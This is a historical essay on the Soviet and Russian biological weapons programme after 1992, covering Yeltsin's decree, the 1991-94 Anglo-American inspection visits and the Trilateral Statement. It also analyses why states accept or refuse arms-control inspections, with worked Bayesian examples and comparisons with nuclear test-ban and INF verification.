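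Yeltsin privately told the American and British governments that the Soviet Union had lied to them, and on 11 April 1992 he signed a decree against the programme. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reports that the decree ended offensive research, closed the test sites and ordered the dismantling of experimental production lines. It also halved the number of people in military biological programmes and cut their research funds by 30 percent. The remaining staff were presumably kept on to work on defence, but outsiders would have found it very hard to tell what they were doing.

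Yeltsin was more guarded in public. His press secretary announced the decree on 16 April as a promise to abide by the 1972 treaty. Yeltsin did not say whether Russia had biological weapons or would destroy any, according to Stars and Stripes' *Yeltsin reaffirms 1972 germ warfare ban* (1992). The Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* went further on 30 April, describing how scientists had tried and failed to engineer new microbes to order, according to an abstract held by the CIA. Yeltsin spoke publicly about Sverdlovsk in late May.

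### What Russia declared in 1992

Members of the convention had recently agreed to report their past offensive and defensive programmes on a document called Form F. Russia filed its form with the United Nations several months after the decree. It was far more honest than the Soviet declarations, and confirmed that offensive research had taken place at several sites, including Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad and the Biopreparat centres at Obolensk and Koltsovo.

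The declaration was still incomplete. Leitenberg calls the form a débâcle, and wrote two decades later that Russia had never supplied a summary of the Soviet programme that met the requirements. Russian officials also disagreed about when the work had ended. In the declaration, they said it stopped on the day of Yeltsin's decree in April. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, said that activities banned by the convention had continued "from 1946 until March 1992", when the President's decree ended them, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. The programme dated from 1928, but he probably started from 1946 because Form F covered only the years since then.

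### The officials who kept their posts

Yeltsin created his disarmament committee on 28 February 1992 and put General Kuntsevich, the former head of the Soviet Army's chemical weapons programme, in charge. Oleg Ignatiev, who had handled biological weapons at the Military-Industrial Commission since the early 1980s, moved to the committee and continued to handle them there. Yeltsin promised Western governments that he would soon dismiss Kuntsevich, Kalinin, Yevstigneyev and another general. But Kalinin and Yevstigneyev, who had advised him to keep the biological weapons programme, stayed in their jobs.

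Evidence soon emerged that people were ignoring the decree. In their private letter of August 1992, Hurd and Eagleburger told Kozyrev that Russian scientists were working towards industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics, "for offensive purposes". Pasechnik had said that experiments of this kind were unfinished when he defected in 1989. If the letter was right, the work had advanced since then, under Gorbachev and perhaps under Yeltsin too. Ken Alibek and a scientist from Pasechnik's old institute also defected in 1992.

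Urban visited the Leningrad institute that December. Its new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Urban pointed out that officials in Moscow had already confirmed the opposite, but Sventitsky did not change his answer. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky. Urban thought little military work was probably still going on there, since Western governments were watching it so closely. Pasechnik suspected inertia as much as conspiracy, because many of his former colleagues were well paid and saw no reason to change jobs.

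The Foreign Ministry could not find out either. Berdennikov said of the people at Biopreparat, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

### Deceived, blocked or indifferent

Hoffman thinks Yeltsin tried to shut the programme down but his own generals subverted him. The letter from Hurd and Eagleburger supports this, because they thought the work was continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. But they had a diplomatic reason to say so, since it let them accuse Russia without accusing its president. Yeltsin also complained that his deputies were stonewalling him, and American compliance reports up to 1995 stated that he wanted to end the programme but could not.

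Leitenberg is much harsher. He thinks Yeltsin was either never serious or completely incompetent, and quotes an American ambassador, James Goodby, as saying that Yeltsin "didn't run his own government". When President Clinton raised the subject in 1996, Yeltsin told Clinton to stop bothering him about it.

Yeltsin probably could not have found out by himself what was happening in every laboratory, but he could have dismissed Kalinin and Yevstigneyev without their cooperation. He had also appointed Kuntsevich, so obstruction by the committee was partly his own doing. In his defence, he needed the army during his conflict with parliament in 1993, and a purge of generals over a programme he had officially ended would have been a strange priority. Most likely, officials deceived him in 1992 and he then lost interest in finding out the truth.

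American officials said in September 1992 that they were convinced of Yeltsin's sincerity. They were probably right at that point, but they could infer very little about the laboratories from his sincerity. After two days of talks in Moscow with senior officials from several ministries, one of the Americans still doubted that those officials knew all the facts themselves.

A foreign government that relies on a leader's word has to assume that he is honest, that he knows what his laboratories are doing and that they obey him. Gorbachev knew enough about the programme that his assurances were lies. Yeltsin apparently believed what he said, but the programme's managers had not told him the truth. Bush could not have told the two cases apart by talking to either man, however well he judged character.

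A leader's assurance still had some value. Yeltsin's decree put anyone who continued the work in breach of orders, gave the Foreign Ministry a document to quote, and led to some dismantling that the Americans could see. Dybvik quotes the State Department's spokesman as saying that Washington now wanted the Russians "to demonstrate effectively" that they had ended the programme.

### Back to denial

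Russia gradually withdrew the admission. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials began to say the Soviet programme had been strictly defensive and had broken no law. Some officials also went back to the story about tainted meat in Sverdlovsk. In early 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that Russia should develop to meet future threats. Such weapons would violate the convention, and Leitenberg noted two years later that nobody in Moscow had withdrawn or clarified the remark. The list also included "psychophysical" weapons, so the remark may have been more loose talk than a plan.

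American findings have become firmer over the same period. In 2005 the State Department charged that Russia still had an offensive programme, citing Moscow's refusal to provide information and the former Soviet weapons officials who still held influential posts (Arms Control Association, 2005). In April 2021 it again assessed that Russia had an offensive programme and was violating Articles I and II of the convention (quoted in NDU Press, 2023). The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) repeated the charge. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department found that the programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

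Outside specialists have been less certain. Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that no one could know whether the three military institutes were still doing offensive work. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the Soviet programme Russia ever dismantled. The State Department may have secret evidence that settles the question. But the reasons reported in 2005 concerned secrecy and personnel, and would fit a government hiding its past as well as one hiding a current programme.

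In May 2026 Russia's representative in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026) treats Germany's failure to file its annual declaration that year as grounds for suspicion. By that standard, Russia's incomplete account of the Soviet programme would be grounds for much stronger suspicion.

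In October 2026 a worker from a plague research institute in Siberia died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) reported that the State Department had formally asked Moscow for more information. Washington also warned that Russia's silence ran counter to its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The reported fear was of an epidemic, not a weapon, but the Soviet network of anti-plague institutes had contributed to the weapons programme, and they were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

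## Visits to suspected biological sites, 1991 to 1994

Assurances from Gorbachev and Yeltsin could not settle what the laboratories were doing, so Britain and the United States sent experts to see for themselves. The experts first entered Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and made three more trips to Russia by January 1994. They saw much that did not fit what their hosts told them, but they never gained access to a military site.

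Biological equipment is dual-use, and Smithson notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that telling peaceful work from military work is hardly easier inside a building than from outside it. An inspector can notice that a building has more capacity, stronger containment or more guards than its stated work requires. Interviews, records and samples may show that the hosts lied about the work. But a defensive programme also handles dangerous microbes, and a room with no sign of weapons work proves little if the hosts had weeks of notice before the visit.

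### Choosing and cleaning four sites

The Soviet side had been preparing for visits for years. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, which uses his original name, Ken Alibek says that around 1986 or 1987 the government asked whether it could open some sites without revealing their purpose. He says many of the scientists and managers involved thought this was impossible.

When Moscow agreed to the visits in the autumn of 1990, General Valentin Yevstigneyev refused to let foreigners into any military site, so Biopreparat, where Alibek was first deputy chief, had to choose which of its own sites to open. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) explains that the industrial fermenters at Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk would have revealed the programme. Biopreparat chose a small immunology institute near Moscow, the bacterial centre at Obolensk, the virus centre at Koltsovo (Vector),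 and Vladimir Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, where it had already removed the evidence.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in every visit in every country, remembers the choice differently. He writes in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research group VERTIC, that the visitors wanted these four because Pasechnik knew them well. Both men may be right, since the two sides negotiated the list. Either way, the list left out the big production plants.

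The negotiations also gave the Soviets time to prepare. Frank Malinoski, an American army medical researcher on the team, recalls in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that Soviet officials stalled for two weeks in London that December, and the team had to go home and start again in January. The weekend before the visits began, Alibek had Obolensk and Vector completely disinfected.

### Two days at each site

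The visitors had two days at each site, and their hosts tried to waste as much of that time as possible. The bus driver had orders not to hurry. Directors gave long lectures and offered plenty of food, vodka and cognac, until the visitors refused it all. Only the hosts could take photographs, and Alibek caused further delay by objecting to a tape recorder.

The director at Obolensk warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. The warning kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. Alibek knew there was no danger, because the rooms had been disinfected and the visitors could have walked through them without protective clothing.

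The inspectors got into one steel chamber, but the light was not working. When Christopher Davis, who led the British group, tried to use a torch, a Soviet scientist grabbed it and the two men struggled. Davis eventually saw dents in the metal and said they came from explosions. The scientist replied that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. He had forgotten his instructions, which were to admit the explosions and say they were tests of defences against germ weapons, a lie that would have been much harder to refute.

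Kelly writes that technical staff at Koltsovo admitted doing smallpox research, and that senior officials then contradicted them. Davis told Frontline that his group had to wait in a room for about an hour, presumably while the staff phoned for instructions. The admission was serious because the World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to keep the virus.

The visitors asked to take air samples and smears. Alibek said he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country, but they were welcome to wait while he asked. They did not press him. He had worried for months that they would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA and, he thought, prove that smallpox was there, but they had none.

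The hosts had removed so much that its absence was suspicious. Malinoski remembers an empty cold room two storeys high that nobody would explain. In Leningrad, one milling machine had been too heavy to move, and the deputy director said it was for milling salt. The scale of the facilities was also hard to explain. Obolensk had three floors of an eight-storey building for plague alone, while the American defensive programme at Fort Detrick occupied two buildings.

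Both sides thought they had done well. Biopreparat reported to the Military-Industrial Commission that the foreigners could prove nothing, and Kelly agrees that they found no "smoking gun". But what the visitors saw matched what Pasechnik had told them, which made his account of other sites more believable. Asked what disproved the claim that the work was defensive, Malinoski cited secret intelligence and Pasechnik's testimony before mentioning the size of the buildings. Someone who had never believed Pasechnik might have found the visits inconclusive.

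### What the Soviet delegation saw in America

In December 1991 thirteen Soviet officials made the return visit. They toured Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Dugway test range in Utah, the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a vaccine maker in Pennsylvania. The first three had belonged to the weapons programme that President Nixon ended in 1969.

Soviet military intelligence had briefed the delegation with satellite photographs and pointed out a suspicious round building at Fort Detrick. The building contained a pile of grey powder. The Americans said it was salt for icy roads, and a colonel tasted it and agreed. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and started removing ceiling tiles, and a third ran up a water tower.

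Alibek says he believed the American programme existed until this trip. He changed his mind when he saw rusty doors, peeling paint and a notebook from 1973 lying in the dust. At Pine Bluff, a building where workers had once filled bomblets housed scientists studying how to stop the body rejecting transplants. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet programme. He also reasoned that these were the sites Soviet intelligence had named, and that it knew of no others.

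Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told one delegate to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons. Alibek told Frontline that Yevstigneyev threatened to dismiss his own officers if they found none. Alibek wrote in his personal report that there was no American programme. But Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary to the delegation's ten-page report, claiming that the visit had proved there was one, and the military directorate recommended that offensive research continue. According to Kelly, the Soviet side argued that the Americans had a mothballed capability, because old fermenters and filling lines were still standing and the test grids at Dugway still worked.

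Alibek left the army in January 1992, resigned from Biopreparat soon afterwards and defected later that year. He wrote his account in the United States. He had quarrelled with Kalinin and lost faith in the programme before the trip, so the visit probably completed a change that had already begun. Davis also thought some of the delegates were convinced, but suspected that others told Yeltsin the Americans could restart their programme within months.

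### The Trilateral Statement of September 1992

Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992, after London and Washington had protested again. Their joint statement, printed in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), begins with eight steps that Russia said it had taken. The first four were Yeltsin's decree of April and the closures and cuts that went with it. The other four were these:

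- Russia had replaced the Defence Ministry department responsible for the offensive programme with one for defence.
- It had sent the United Nations a declaration about its past work.
- Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, with foreign experts invited and a public report to follow.
- Parliament had recommended a law to enforce the convention.

The rest of the statement concerned what would happen next. The last column of the table draws mainly on Kelly.

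| Subject | What the statement said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-military sites | Russia would accept visits to any of them at any time, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings, subject to commercial secrecy | Visits to four sites in 1993 and 1994, under tighter limits |
| Return visits | Russians would make comparable visits to American and British non-military sites | Four visits in 1994 |
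| Russia's own account | Russia would give details of dismantling on request and clarify its UN declaration | No full account |
| Independent scientists | They would be able to join investigations | Russian academics sat on the inquiry into Pasechnik's institute |
| Military sites | Working groups would "address" reciprocal visits, with the same kind of access | No visits |
| Past programmes | Working groups would consider a confidential exchange of details | Full British and American accounts, and a disappointing Russian one |
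| Other subjects | Working groups would discuss monitoring, excess capacity, defence, conversion, public reports and exchanges of scientists | Talks, but no working programme |

The statement was weakest on military sites, where Russia agreed only to further talks, although it agreed outright to visits at non-military sites. The statement also left reciprocity vague. Kelly says it was never clear whether Russia would receive as many visits as Britain and the United States together, or as many as each of them.

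The terms for non-military sites did not last long either. By 12 May 1993 negotiators had agreed detailed rules to protect commercial secrets. These restricted recording and sampling, and introduced "managed access", under which the host may shield things it considers sensitive. Managed access works only if the host cooperates, because an inspector can't tell whether what is being shielded is a trade secret or a weapon.

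### Four sites or five?

British ministers gave Parliament two different totals for the visits to Russia. One answer, in Hansard (1994), was that experts had visited five non-military sites, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994. The other, in Hansard (1999), was four, on trips from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994.

Kelly's list explains the difference. The fifth site was Pasechnik's old institute, where British and American experts attended the Russian inquiry as observers from 18 to 21 November 1992. The September date is probably a mistake, since Kelly also dates that trip to October.

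At the inquiry, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, and the observers left frustrated. The later trips went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and (for a second time) Obolensk in January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors found large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. This was good evidence of Soviet activity after 1975, but it could not show what Russia was doing in 1994.

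Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site, so the visitors could see a neighbouring organisation only by using one of their four visits.

The public learned almost nothing from the visits. In Hansard (1994), a defence minister explains that the three governments could exchange information only in confidence. Even the names of the sites stayed secret for years, so the other members of the convention could not judge the evidence.

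### Pfizer, Evans Medical and an unanswered letter

The Russians made their return visits in February and March 1994. They chose two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut, and a government animal-disease laboratory off New York. The Indiana site had been an American anthrax plant in the Second World War and had been derelict for decades. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally.

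The Russians also visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. In fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With advice from government officials, the company easily showed it had nothing to hide. Kelly doubts the visits to Pfizer threatened its business either, but the dispute alarmed the whole American drug industry.

This alarm had lasting effects. From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to check compliance, and in Hansard (2000) a British minister still hoped it would succeed. The United States rejected it in July 2001. According to Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, the official reason was that the protocol would not work, but Washington also wanted to protect its biodefence secrets, and companies feared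 that theirs would be stolen. Kelly lists Pfizer's experience among the causes. A former UN inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues thought that industry had accepted inspections for chemical weapons partly out of "historical guilt", which drug companies did not feel.

Meanwhile, the trilateral talks had stalled over military sites. In April 1994 the three sides discussed "Rules of the Road" for visiting them at a meeting in London. The rules would have limited each visit to two days, defined the sites narrowly and required both sides to agree the objectives beforehand. Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia did not give its account until that autumn, and it contained much less than Britain and the United States expected.

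By late 1995 the two sides were also arguing about sites that had been active before 1975 and about facilities in third countries. In April 1996 the Russian Foreign Minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. By then the United States had given up on the process. Reciprocity had given Russia a respectable way to stall, but the process would probably have failed anyway, because Russia would not open the military institutes.

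### Access that came with money

Other foreigners got into former weapons laboratories by helping to pay for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, the former Soviet states had cut or ended funding for the programme's research and production centres. In the mid-1990s the United States began cooperative projects with these centres, including joint research meant to stop unemployed scientists from selling their skills. Smithson, an independent researcher, has visited 16 Soviet weapons facilities and interviewed over a hundred of the scientists. By comparison, the official British and American teams saw seven sites in Russia between 1991 and 1994.

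Stepnogorsk, one of the plants that Biopreparat had kept off the 1991 list, was in Kazakhstan. In June 1992, two months after Yeltsin's decree, a Kazakh defence official showed Alibek a draft agreement to run the plant jointly with Biopreparat and asked whether he would like to manage it, but Alibek declined. Kazakhstan, now independent and with little reason to protect Moscow's secrets, later changed course. It let American officials inspect the plant in 1995 and accepted American money to dismantle it. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) uses the Kazakh sites to show the technical and financial difficulty of converting such places to civilian work.

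Paying for access was a limited way to check compliance, and the Russian Defence Ministry's institutes stayed closed. Kelly thinks that such projects gave some confidence that sites were changing and scientists were staying put, but that they rarely revealed much about the past or proved that Russia was now obeying the convention. An institute that wanted a grant had good reason to show its sponsors the work they were funding, but less reason to discuss anything else.

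### Stronger powers in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that foreign inspectors did not have in Russia. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and kept economic sanctions in place. Its inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the right to go anywhere. Kelly and others who had taken part in the visits to Russia joined UNSCOM.

Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM then found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

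Smithson takes the Iraqi case as proof that biological inspections can work. Kelly doubted in 2002 that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had permanently given up its biological weapons. Much of the difference between the two countries comes from how much outside pressure backed the inspectors. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, while Russia had a veto in the Security Council.

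Kelly also thought it "remotely possible" that both countries had ended their programmes. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had ended its own. It had destroyed its weapons in secret without keeping convincing records, so UNSCOM, even with its powers, could not clear Iraq.

### Better tools and the will to use them

Better tools would have helped in Russia. The visitors of 1991 could not examine documents, took no samples, and met perhaps thirty people at institutes with thousands of staff. They learned most from technicians who strayed from the prepared answers and scientists who boasted in the corridors, so longer interviews without managers present would probably have revealed more. Purchasing records would have allowed the kind of check that worked in Iraq. Sampling might have detected the smallpox at Koltsovo. Repeat visits could show change, and Obolensk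 did dismantle some of its equipment, though Kelly is not sure the visits were the only reason.

The 1992 statement had promised samples, interviews and recordings, but the negotiators then bargained much of this away. No tool could make up for Russia's refusal to open its military institutes or give a full account of the past. Western governments also lacked determination. Malinoski came home in 1991 as the Gulf War was beginning and found that Washington had more urgent business. He thinks the two governments should have demanded at once that the institutes stop their work and list their scientists. Kelly found it hardest to keep political leaders interested, because other disputes with Russia looked easier to settle.

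## When a commitment is evidence of restraint and when it is cover

Between 1987 and 1991 Soviet officials let foreigners visit four Biopreparat institutes, the Krasnoyarsk radar and part of the chemical weapons centre at Shikhany, and misled them at each site. Honest governments also admit visitors, so an observer who knows only that a state has done so, or has signed a treaty, has to ask how likely a cheater would have been to do the same.

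A commitment is informative only if a cheater is less likely to make it than an honest state. A costly signal, which a state with something to hide would find much harder to send, is therefore better evidence than a promise. A grand signing ceremony is expensive, but it doesn't help an observer tell the two kinds of state apart because it costs both the same.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. As a made-up example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is cheating. Out of 1,000 such states, 300 would be cheating and 700 would be honest.

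Suppose first that they can all join a treaty that has no inspections, and that 95 percent of the honest states and 90 percent of the cheaters sign. Of the 935 signatories, 665 are honest and 270, or about 29 percent, are cheaters. A signature therefore lowers the observer's suspicion by only about one percentage point.

Now suppose the treaty requires intrusive inspection, which 70 percent of honest states accept but only 10 percent of cheaters. This time 490 honest states and 30 cheaters join, and the chance that a member is cheating falls to about 6 percent:

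0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.06

Of the 480 states that refuse, 270 are cheating and 210 are honest, so a refusal raises the probability that a state is cheating to only about 56 percent.

How much a refusal raises suspicion depends heavily on how many honest states have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. If only 20 percent of honest states would accept inspections, a refusal raises suspicion from 30 percent to just 33. How much acceptance lowers suspicion depends on what the inspectors could find. If the host chooses the sites and has weeks to clean them, perhaps 60 percent of cheaters would accept, and acceptance would lower suspicion only to 27 percent. The Biopreparat visits of 1991 took place on roughly these terms, and the visitors learned much more from the size of the buildings than from Moscow's consent.

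### Why honest states keep inspectors out

Inspectors who look for banned weapons also see other things, some of which could help their own government in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a model around this problem. One state might arm in secret, and another watches it. The first state will keep to a deal only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

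[s + p(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and p is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the benefit of the deal, which a cheater would lose. G is the gain from the new weapons, and c is the cost of the effort. A successful effort also ends the deal, because the model assumes that new weapons become obvious at once. If a weapon is very useful and quick to build, p has to be high to deter cheating.

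This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspectors would learn so much that their government would do better to attack or outbuild the inspected state than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether the inspected state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that without a deal, a state in their model shuts inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even though everyone already knows it is arming.

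Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because it was weak. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and its minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared France would realise that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little. Khrushchev had a similar worry, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

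Senior American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, and their mistake contributed to a war. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or sites connected with his security. The officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it had none. However, according to the investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion, Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so the officials were less wrong about his intentions than about his weapons.

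### Weapons that resemble ordinary industry

The conflict between assurance and exposure is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets the inspectors would see. The study covers 24 technologies in 29 cases, because some of the technologies changed over time.

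The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence, because warships are easy to recognise and inspectors in shipyards could have learned many other secrets. A plant that makes nuclear fuel looks much the same whether the fuel is for power stations or bombs, but inspectors there learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and most states have accepted them. West German officials even saw an advantage in inspections, which could show Moscow that their country was not building a bomb.

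Vaynman and Volpe find a "dead zone" with almost no agreements for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 are all in it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the only agreement in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed because of its verification problems.

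Their classification of biotechnology is debatable. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised weapons with widespread civilian counterparts. Yet they count chemical technology as narrowly used and biotechnology as widely used, which conveniently separates the treaty that has inspectors from the one that doesn't. Their framework explains very well why a vaccine plant made such good cover, but it is less helpful in explaining why chemical companies accepted inspectors and drug companies did not.

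The two studies also disagree about missiles. In 1964 a proposed freeze failed because Moscow rejected inspections, but the 1972 agreement needed none. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets on their launch pads. American analysts wrote in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 they could easily tell the two apart. Both changes probably helped, and by 1972 the two governments could reach an agreement without exposing their other secrets to inspectors.

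### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he often said that any more would amount to spying.

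Under Eisenhower, American officials insisted that the number of on-site inspections must rest on scientific facts, not a political decision. For some time the usual American figure was 20 a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors expected on Soviet territory. By late 1962 it was eight to ten. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the talks, reported that it had fallen to seven, and Burr and Montford say that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both the American seven and the Soviet three were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

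A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections, and in December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to accept. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, and the treaty the governments signed in August did not ban underground tests.

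Statistically, the two sides were not far apart. Suppose 100 unidentified tremors occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 3 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. The real odds would have been better, because inspectors would have chosen sites more cleverly and a cheater would probably have needed several tests. Still, neither number of visits could have brought Washington close to certainty.

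Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces such arguments in American test-ban policy from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's summary of her work, instruments limit what a government can detect, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. "Adequate" verification is therefore a political judgment. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) similarly separates monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a judgment "made at the political level".

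People who opposed the test ban for other reasons could always ask for more certainty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted the United States could verify a ban, but they also believed the country had to keep testing to stay ahead. Other critics argued that the Soviets could muffle an explosion inside a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how easily a government could dig such a cavity unnoticed. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, argues that opponents of a ban presented uncertainties in monitoring as a fatal flaw. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, accepted imperfect checks because he thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty.

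A government can test a refusal by offering to protect whatever secret the other side says it is worried about. If the other side then keeps finding new objections, it looks more suspicious. Kennedy made such an offer, and Khrushchev still refused. But precautions against spying would not have stopped inspectors from noticing Soviet weakness, and Khrushchev could hardly give that as his reason. His refusal was therefore poor evidence that he planned secret nuclear tests, though it may still have done lasting harm. Chayes (2021) connects the failure to agree on seven inspections with the later failure of talks on verifying chemical and biological weapons, which no country could check from outside.

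### The Soviet cases compared

The table gives the time from the start of each deception until outsiders had good evidence of it. For Sverdlovsk, it also gives the time until the first official suspicions.

| Case | What Moscow hid | Cover | Who knew | What exposed it | Years until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile claims | How few long-range missiles it had | Boasts of mass production | Khrushchev and senior officers | Satellite photographs, supported by a spy | About 4 |
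| Missiles in Cuba | Nuclear missiles on the island | Farm aid, exercises and "defensive" arms | Top leaders and a few planners | Aerial photographs | 0.1 (five weeks after the first missiles landed) |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Its early-warning purpose | Space tracking | The Defence Minister and General Staff; later, party staff and other ministers | Satellite photographs | About 2 |
| Biological weapons programme | Its offensive purpose | Civilian medicine and vaccines | A small circle with special clearance | A defector | About 18 |
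| Sverdlovsk anthrax | Its escape from a military laboratory | Tainted meat | The military and KGB; some local doctors guessed | Yeltsin's admission, then autopsies and wind records | 1 to suspicion, 13 to admission |
| Novichok | New nerve agents | A tour to show there was "nothing to hide" | Party leaders, generals and the chemists | A chemist's newspaper articles | About 20 |

Photographs revealed the missiles and the radar within four years. The laboratory programmes stayed secret much longer, until people exposed them. The biological programme stayed hidden even though it employed about 65,000 people, according to Smithson. Inspectors exposed none of the six deceptions, because Moscow admitted no inspectors who were free to choose where to look.

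These times probably make deception look shorter-lived than it is, since a secret that nobody has discovered can't appear in the table.

### The INF Treaty as a contrasting case

The table includes all six cases because Moscow deceived somebody. They show that cheaters sign treaties, but not how often honest states do, and how strongly a signature indicates restraint depends on both. Someone who knew only these cases would expect far too much cheating. Baker notes that most observers think Washington and Moscow largely complied with their treaties limiting nuclear forces. Almost all the states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have not acquired them.

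The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the clearest contrast. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side present. Each side could also inspect the other's missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that. Inspectors lived outside one missile factory in each country for up to 13 years. A government that meant to keep a secret force of these missiles would have found these terms very hard to accept.

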